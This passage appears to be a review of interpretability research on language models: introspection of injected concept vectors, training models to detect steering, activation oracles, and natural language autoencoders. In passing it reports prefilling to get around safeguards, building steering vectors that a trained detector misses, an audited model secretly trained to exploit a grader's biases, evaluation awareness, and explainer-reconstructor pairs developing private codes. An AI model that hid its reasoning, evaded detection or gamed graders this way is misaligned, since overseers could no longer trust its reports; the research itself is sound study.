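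With a plain question, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how the KV cache carries information from earlier positions and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, averaged over nine concepts. Because the document hardly changed the answers in trials without an injection, it can't simply have made the model more likely to say "yes" in general.

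The document had very different effects on two larger models. The table gives the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

With the document, Llama said yes in 97% of the trials that had no injection.

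Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of document. A prompt that wrongly claimed the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate one on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than either, with accuracies from 68% to 84%. The highest accuracy came with a page of meaningless Latin filler. The model evidently doesn't need an explanation of the cache to answer correctly. But, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede, the vague question is also easier to answer without any self-monitoring, because a stored concept vector may directly make a concept salient.

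Injection changed the answers to control questions more when the model was less certain. For facts the model knew well, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. For questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points, and under several prompts it exceeded the shift for the question about injection. A general push toward "yes" would produce this pattern. With the document on introspection, however, the probability of "yes" to the question about injection shifted by 39.1 points, more than for any control question. Noise alone does not explain the result, because random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors.

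Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, whose order they shuffled. A vector for "death" may promote the word "death", but it doesn't favour the digit next to that word in the list. They read the answer at layer 62 with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final activation.

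With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect answer conveys $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of information. The best prompt achieved 1.66 bits. The prompt with the accurate description and the document on introspection achieved 1.05 bits, about as much as sorting the concepts into two equal groups without error. Under this prompt, the model chose "programming" in almost every trial with the "programming" vector, but also in 43% of all trials. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

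### A forced word that the model accepts as its own

Another of Lindsey's experiments also depended on a stored edit. He gave a Claude model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually apologised and called the word an accident. But when he added a vector for "bread" at the tokens of the original sentence, Opus 4.1 apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason for its choice. This did not happen when he added the vector only at the later question, and it also depended on the vector matching the forced word.

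Training could plausibly have produced this route. Users sometimes write the start of a model's answer themselves to get around its safeguards, and developers train models to resist this. Comparing a word in its own turn with the word it had been about to produce would help a model do so. The keys and values at earlier positions can store this prediction, and Lindsey suggests that some attention heads use their QK circuits to make the comparison. If so, the edit would work by changing the stored prediction.

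A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the sentence seem to be about bread, so the forced word fits. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but a model can do that and still treat the sentence as related to bread. Either way, this judgement seems to use a different mechanism from the reports of injected thoughts, because it was most sensitive to edits slightly more than halfway through the network, and edits at the layer that worked best for injected thoughts had no such effect.

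### Detection without content

A model that can report an edit might recognise the injected concept, or it might detect only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue for the second. They ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,272 on Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts and a range of layers and strengths. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

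Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, and Llama in 4% to 32%. They identified the concept correctly much less often, at most 14% of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the program had injected.

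The wrong guesses are less conclusive than they seem, because the judge had instructions to be extremely lenient about correct answers. If it accepted "sea" for "ocean", it counted near misses as correct, which would partly explain why the remaining errors look unrelated to the injected concept.

Other experiments separate detection from identification more directly. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped steering before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept far less often when they had added the vector at layer 50 or later. Continued steering therefore helps the model produce the right word, as it would in any other text, but has little effect on detection.

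The timing of the guesses also suggests that Qwen's default guess comes first unless the vector has had time to push the answer towards the right concept. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words with the vector added at layer 20, and after about 43 words with it added at layer 35.

*Latent Introspection* appears to contradict this account, because the model could often pick the right concept from a list after steering had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injected content can persist in the cache without the model recognising it as injected. For example, a stored "death" vector might make attention favour the word "death" in the list, which would lead the model to give the correct digit. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't exclude this. Across their prompts, detection and identification were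 correlated in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen (0.68), but not significantly in the two larger models. The prompt that gave the best identification left detection at chance. Both sets of results are consistent with the cache containing the concept while the model's "yes" depends mostly on a more general sign of disturbance.

### Whether unusual text explains the reports

That general sign could come from the text rather than from monitoring of internal states. A model steered towards the ocean assigns more probability to words about the sea and less to the ordinary words of the prompt. It might then infer from these improbable words that someone has injected a thought. Macar and colleagues call this explanation probability matching.

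To test whether a steered model's reports depend on access to its own state, Lederman and Mahowald showed it a conversation between a researcher and another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The steered model had no evidence either way, but for many choices of the layer where the vector was added, it said yes as often as it did about itself. When the vector was added at early layers, it said yes much more often about itself. An earlier version of their paper took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state.

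They have since lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about another model was much longer than the one about the model itself, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, the rate of yes answers was also low. With a short prompt about another model, the rate rose considerably, though it often stayed below the rate for the model itself. There may still be some difference, but it depends on details of wording that have nothing to do with internal access.

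Steering also made Qwen agree with false claims in the same format. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind in 16%. It still reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with these false claims at those layers. Steering therefore pushes Qwen towards "yes" in a way that depends on the format of the question, but this effect doesn't seem large enough to explain all of the reports.

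Removing the vector before the question does not rule out probability matching either. The model processed the opening exchange under steering, so it could have computed a mismatch between expected and actual words then and stored the result in the cache. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that models can't reliably distinguish an edit to their activations from a matched change to their input. They note that changing the input alters internal states too, so a model could have access to the disturbance and still be wrong about its source.

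### The circuit behind a "yes"

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the computation that leads a model to answer "yes" when a vector has been injected. They studied Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, and added vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37. To examine the MLPs, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what an MLP computes.

They found two groups of features, which they call gates and evidence carriers. Gates are mostly in later layers, promote the answer "No", and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers number in the hundreds of thousands and are mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the state moves in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates.

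A simplified formula shows how this can detect edits with different contents. Let $\delta$ be the injected change, $u_k$ the direction to which evidence carrier $k$ responds, and $c_k$ how strongly it suppresses the gate. The gate's activity is then

$$g = \max\Big(0,\; b - \sum_k c_k \max(0,\, u_k \cdot \delta)\Big),$$

where $b$ is its activity without an injection. Suppose $b = 5$ and there are two carriers with $c_k = 1$ that respond to opposite directions of length one. An edit of length 2 in either direction lowers the gate's activity to 3, and an edit of length 5 in either direction switches it off. The gate itself contains no information about which carrier was active.

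The real gates followed a similar pattern, with less activity at large positive and negative strengths. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. A single "yes" direction cannot explain this, because reversing a vector that points towards it makes the vector point away from it. Lindsey's success with negative concept vectors fits the same explanation.

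When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their unsteered activity during steered runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' steered activity into unsteered runs led the model to report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Ablating the features that most promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect, so the added vector seems to work mainly by removing a default "No".

The gates had much less influence on whether the model could name the concept. To measure this separately, Macar and colleagues supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let the model complete the sentence. Resetting the gates lowered correct completions only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Identification worked best with edits in late layers, while detection worked best with edits in middle layers. These results support the separation between detection and identification that Lederman and Mahowald inferred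 from behaviour, although some evidence carriers respond to specific concepts, such as geological terms for "granite".

The circuit appears during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to prefer one of two answers over the other. Macar and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model and the version trained to imitate good answers often claimed to detect an injected vector when there was none. These false claims almost disappeared after direct preference optimisation, but training the model to imitate only the preferred answers did not have this effect. Preference data from any single subject area produced some ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, so the ability does not seem to come from examples about a model's own mind.

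Training thus shaped both the default "No" and the features that can suppress it, so an edit can lead to a correct report through a mechanism that developed for another purpose. Macar and colleagues have not identified that purpose or explained why preference training has this effect.

They argue that a distributed, non-linear circuit is hard to reconcile with a general push towards answering "yes". But the gates respond to negative answers to many kinds of questions, so suppressing them could also weaken other denials that have little support. One could check this by measuring the gates while a steered model agrees to a false claim, such as the one about the cow. If the gates were equally suppressed, the circuit would explain the false reports as well as the true ones.

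### Signals that fade before the output

A model can deny an injection even when the edit makes its intermediate layers favor "yes". In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the logit lens showed "yes" emerging at around layer 48, after the last edited layer. Its probability approached 100% near layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and fall in trials where their two larger models denied an injection. For unrelated questions, steering mostly lowered the internal preference for "yes".

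Logit lens results call for some caution, because the method decodes an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 could be a report that later layers suppress, or an intermediate result that those layers would have changed anyway. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged claims of unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

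Macar and colleagues found some evidence that the report is suppressed. When they removed the direction that controls Gemma's refusals, correct detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to detect edits also raises the detection rate. However, removing the refusal direction left the gates largely intact, so refusal and the default "No" seem to be at least partly separate obstacles. Nobody has shown that either one causes the drop in Qwen's last layers.

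An unedited model can also hold a concept that never affects its words. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about a word unrelated to it, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with the vector for that word. The alignment was usually above the level for other, unrelated words even when he told the models not to think about the word, but it was stronger when he told them to. In the Claude 3 models, the alignment persisted to the final layer. In Opus 4.1, it was strong in some earlier layers but returned to the normal level by the final layer, where it could no longer influence the next word.

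Lindsey suggests that newer models may predict the next word of the sentence more confidently, so that this prediction outweighs everything else by the end of the network. The model would then need no special mechanism for keeping a thought out of its output. A vector for a concept can therefore be clearly present in the middle of the network even when it can't be detected in the text or the model's final token probabilities.

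## Training a model to read or explain activations

If models usually fail to report an added vector because nothing connects it to the words of the answer, a small amount of training should create that connection. If training failed, that would suggest the layers after the edit can't recover the vector at all.

### Teaching a model to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, ran this experiment on seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each. In each detection example, the prompt asked about an injection, and a program could add a vector at the prompt's last token, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The training set covered 500 concepts at six strengths.

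Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector, and the correct answer named the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a concept other than the injected one. An eighth contained random noise of the same magnitude as a concept vector, and the rest contained no vector. To preserve the models' other abilities, the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions.

They then tested 121 new concepts.

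| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported an injection in the main control trials, which had no vector. In further tests, however, Gemma 2 9B reported an injection for 6% of random vectors, and its false positive rate reached 4% to 6% when the researchers varied the token position. When they trained and tested the model with vectors added a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection every time. Gemma 2 9B identified the injected concept in 89% of cases when the prompt named the wrong one, but in only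 70% when earlier text had primed it with another concept.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had expected detection to work from a standard result in statistics. If natural activations vary around their average with covariance $\Sigma$, the best possible detector of a known vector $v$ has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another. Adding a vector of length 2 shifts them by half a standard deviation in the first direction and by four in the second, so the same edit stands out eight times as much where activations vary less. Detection should also rise sharply with strength, as it did in Gemma, which detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

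The detector worked on other kinds of vector only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference in means. Gemma detected 89% of vectors from one type of linear classifier, whose cosine similarity with the training vectors was 0.80, but only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, whose cosine similarity was 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognise particular directions, not anomalies in general. The training data encouraged this by pairing random noise with the answer "no". Someone who wanted to steer such a model undetected could build the vector by a different method.

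The training was light, but it cut Gemma's accuracy on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the LoRA correction at 70% strength raised accuracy to 66.5% and still left a detection rate of 77%. The Qwen models lost less accuracy.

### Detection without resistance

Models trained to detect steering followed it more often than the original models did, even though a model that notices an edit could in principle correct for it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked factual questions while steering towards a plausible wrong answer. In all five models they tested, the wrong answer became more frequent after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the original models often gave incoherent answers under strong steering (55% of Qwen 32B's answers at the highest strength), whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

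When both models were steered towards compliance, the same Qwen model complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. Fine-tuning had already raised its compliance without steering from 1% to 23%, so it had damaged the model's safety training, and most of the gap may be unrelated to steering. The researchers suggest that the report and the steered behaviour depend on different paths, and that nothing the model computes for the report feeds back to cancel the edit.

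### A new route or an existing one

Training may have built a path from the edit to the report, or it may have exposed one that the model already had. To find out, Fonseca Rivera and Africa tracked the disturbance in Gemma, meaning the difference between the steered and unsteered activations at each layer. Disturbances from different concepts turned gradually towards a shared direction. Their average cosine with it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the edit took place, to about 0.75 at layer 41. A single formula,

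$$\hat\Delta_c = A v_c + b,$$

with one matrix $A$ and one constant vector $b$ for all concepts, predicted the final disturbance for new concepts with a cosine of 0.85. A rescaled copy of the original vector reached only 0.44. This comparison flatters the matrix, because the rescaled copy has no constant term. If the final disturbances already have a cosine of about 0.75 with their average, a prediction that ignored the concept entirely would do nearly as well.

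The original Gemma transforms added vectors in a similarly regular way, and the same kind of formula predicted its disturbances with a cosine of 0.79. However, adding the disturbance predicted for the original model to the trained model did not trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that the original weights already carried the edit forward and that training redirected this computation towards a new output, the word "yes".

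*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports stronger evidence that the route already existed, because its training had far less capacity to create one. The researchers trained only a single constant vector, which was added in every run. This raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives. The vector is the same with and without an injection, so it can't carry information about the edit, and the model's unchanged weights must have carried that information instead.

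Such a constant can still let through a signal that was previously blocked. For example, suppose a unit computes $\max(0, x - 3)$ and an injection raises $x$ from 0 to 2. The unit outputs 0 with or without the injection. If a trained constant adds 3 to the input, the outputs become 0 and 2, and later layers can tell the two cases apart. The unit's weights haven't changed, but it may never have passed on this signal in ordinary use. A detector that emerges after training therefore shows that the edit left a recoverable trace, but not whether the original model used it.

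### Giving an activation to another model

Researchers can also record an activation in one run and insert it into another, where a model describes it in words. *Patchscopes* (2024) set out a general scheme for this. The user takes an activation from a chosen source prompt, model, layer and token position, and inserts it at a chosen target prompt, model, layer and position. For example, the user could take the activation at "France" in a news report and insert it at a blank token in a prompt that asks for a description.

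The receiving model gets no training for this task, so its input is unfamiliar, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Steering raises the same concern. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, addresses the problem by training a verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. A prompt gives the target model an attribute, such as a pirate's personality. LatentQA records activations from the conversation, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" A proprietary language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

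Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to more varied tasks. Their verbalizers, called activation oracles, receive each recorded vector $v_i$ at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

This is additive steering with a vector whose norm equals that of the activation it is added to. Unlike in ordinary steering, the receiving model has been trained to use the added vector when generating text.

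The training set contained about a million examples. Besides the LatentQA questions, it included yes-or-no classification questions and a task in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the recorded activations. This last task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

### Reading the state or recovering the text

An oracle that can reconstruct the text around an activation could answer many questions from that text alone, without learning anything about the model's internal processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound.

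One remedy is to ask for facts that the text does not contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this with PersonaQA, in which the target model is fine-tuned on invented biographies. The prompt then gives only a person's name, and the verbalizer has to state a fact such as their favourite food. Earlier verbalizers scored barely above chance. On their own version of PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy for three open models from about 5% without training to about 14%.

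Those scores are low, but the test was unusually well controlled because the oracles' own weights could not have supplied the correct answers. The oracles came from the original models, which had never seen the biographies. The same is true of a test with 20 models that each had a secret word. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

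The activations must therefore contain some information about the invented facts. But the model doesn't need information about pizza to continue the prompt "My name is Maria Silva", so the oracle may be decoding information that doesn't affect the model's next words. Oracles also answer confidently when they are wrong, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

### Natural language autoencoders

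LatentQA and its successors need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

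$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h),$$

where $V$ stands for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model. The activation replaces a token's embedding in the verbalizer's prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages and applies a learned linear map and shift to its own last activation to reconstruct the original. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

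An untrained copy of the model wrote nonsense when it received an activation in this position. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on summaries of the source text, written by Claude Opus 4.5. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. For open models, they also made the inserted vector much longer than a normal embedding. They suspect a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches later layers that can interpret it.

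The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. If activations differ from their average by a squared distance of 0.5 and from their reconstructions by a squared distance of 0.15, the score is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The first training stage gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full method gave 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

### Good reconstructions and false explanations

A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to recover much of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it shows nothing more. A text could identify an activation without explaining it, just as a library call number identifies a book without describing its plot.

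The objective also doesn't penalize false claims that leave the reconstruction unchanged. Suppose one explanation reads "a text about Korean history" and another adds "which mentions King Jungjong". If the reconstructor returns the same vector for both, they earn the same reward, whether or not the text mentions him. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes this gap as a property of the objective, regardless of the model or its size. In an artificial setting with known facts, explainers and reconstructors trained together also developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

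Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own models. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its passages or translating it into French hardly worsened the reconstruction. But the explanations contained many false claims about the source text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

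Similarly, Chalnev's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear classifiers were better at determining what the same activations contained.

Still, the explanations can contain more than a copy of the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests in which Qwen3-8B had to infer hidden attributes, such as a writer's native language from an English essay. Qwen3-8B usually did better with explanations of four to eight activations than with the essay. The explanations evidently made some of what the model had computed about the writer easier to use.

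Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, its explanations may draw on its own knowledge rather than on the activation. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that developers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of a grading system. The explanations often named this motive. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the same knowledge. The verbalizer helped to find the hidden motive, which was the audit's goal, but its explanations are weaker evidence that the activation at a given token expressed that motive.

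### Checking an explanation by editing it

An intervention can test whether an explanation is related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered with the difference between the two. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half of the completions followed the new rhyme. Replacing the original activation with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation, without amplifying the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

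In another test, they edited explanations to replace a reward for even numbers with a penalty. The resulting vector made Opus choose odd numbers more often than a random vector did, although the edit did not mention choosing odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that this makes the state a belief about rewards. Changing a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, could have the same effect.

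They raise the same objection about explanations that mention being tested. Such explanations became more common when researchers steered Opus towards awareness of evaluation, and usually less common when they made the prompts more realistic. But a state that encodes only how artificial a prompt looks would follow the same pattern.

### From an edited explanation to a steering vector

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used such edits to make a model reason more briefly. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and check their work again after they have found the answer. Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at 35 points in a single solution, each just before the model expressed doubt. The last paragraph of each explanation predicted the text to come. He replaced it with a fixed sentence predicting that the solution would continue, then averaged the changes:

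$$\delta_i = R(\text{edited } z_i) - R(z_i), \qquad N \propto \sum_{i=1}^{35} \frac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|}.$$

During later problems, the program scales $N$ to the same length as the current activation and adds it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. It no longer needs the verbalizer or the reconstructor.

Single edits had the effect their wording suggested. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit predicting doubt raised the share of continuations that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. Before paragraphs that began with "Wait", an edit predicting continuation lowered the share that began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector lowered it to 94.1%.

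The table compares the averaged vector with simpler methods on two sets of maths problems. The first set contains only school problems that the model had always solved in earlier runs.

| Method | School maths: tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) | MATH-500: tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Difference in means | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
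| Prompt asking for brevity | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −18.9% to 0% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0 to +0.35 |

On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 school problems, VERS used 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 points of accuracy. The prompt used 34.9% fewer and lost 0.09 points. Vitenko also compared VERS with three published methods on 400 other problems. VERS at half strength used 29.8% fewer tokens and lost 1.62 points, while a steering method called SEAL used 18.6% fewer and lost 1.75. Banning the words that open paragraphs of doubt, such as "Wait", throughout the reasoning reduced tokens by 30.5% but lowered accuracy by 5.06 points. DEER, which stops the reasoning once the confidence score for a trial answer is high enough, used 37.6% fewer tokens and lost 2.94 points.

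With a linear conversion and retuned strength, the vector also cut token use by 30% to 35% on three larger Qwen3 models. But accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points at every size. Vitenko suspects that the steering removed checks the model needed, but has not separated this from other effects.

The results are stronger evidence about the vector than about the explanations. The autoencoder explained only 30% of the variance on reasoning text, compared with 63% on web and chat text, and the explanations sometimes quoted sentences that didn't exist. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written texts, not derived from any activation, would have produced an equally good vector. If so, the method would depend on the reconstructor's general ability to turn sentences into directions, and the verbalizer would add nothing.

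One of his checks also helps explain why the effects of brief edits last. He reprocessed 789 steered answers with and without the edits, keeping the words the same. The edits stored in the cache changed 99.1% of later token probabilities by less than 20%, so most of the lasting effect here probably came from the words the edits had produced. A few decisive tokens could still have depended on the cache.

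### Training a model to do without the vector

Steering can also provide the training signal for a model that later runs without steering. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026) had a model attempt maths problems, then separated the attempts that reached the right answer within a set number of tokens from the rest. They used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a steering vector.

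They then made two copies of the model. The student writes an answer without steering. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, processes the same problem and the student's words, with the vector added at every position of the answer. At each position $t$, training moves the student's next-token probabilities $p^S_t$ towards the teacher's $p^T_t$ by reducing

$$\sum_{w} p^T_t(w)\,\log\frac{p^T_t(w)}{p^S_t(w)},$$

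with a cap on how much any single word can contribute. If the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the student learns to raise it. Heyman and Vandeputte trained an edit to reproduce the effect of a prompt, whereas here the weights learn to reproduce the effect of an edit.

The finished student runs without the vector or the teacher. On five models, its average accuracy over four maths competitions was 2.2 to 4.7 points higher than the original model's. It also had the highest average among the methods tested, which included reinforcement learning and a teacher that could see reference solutions. It led the second-best method by 0.1 to 1.6 points. On a coding benchmark, one of the models solved 70.9% of problems at least once in 12 attempts, up from 65.7%.

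The vector may partly encode finishing within the token limit, because the successful group contains only attempts that did so, and many of the others were correct but longer. Steering raised the share of unsuccessful attempts that the model could complete correctly from 26.6% to 66.0%, but those continuations also had a token limit. Lu and colleagues also chose the layer and strength on the same problems, which biases the 66.0% figure upward.

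After training, the student assigns different probabilities to words. Training compared only these probabilities, so the student's activations need not move along the original vector. The student developed its new route to the output through ordinary training, with tokens as input and a score on the predicted text. Its success shows that weights can learn much of the edit's effect on the text. It doesn't show how the edit produced that effect in the teacher.
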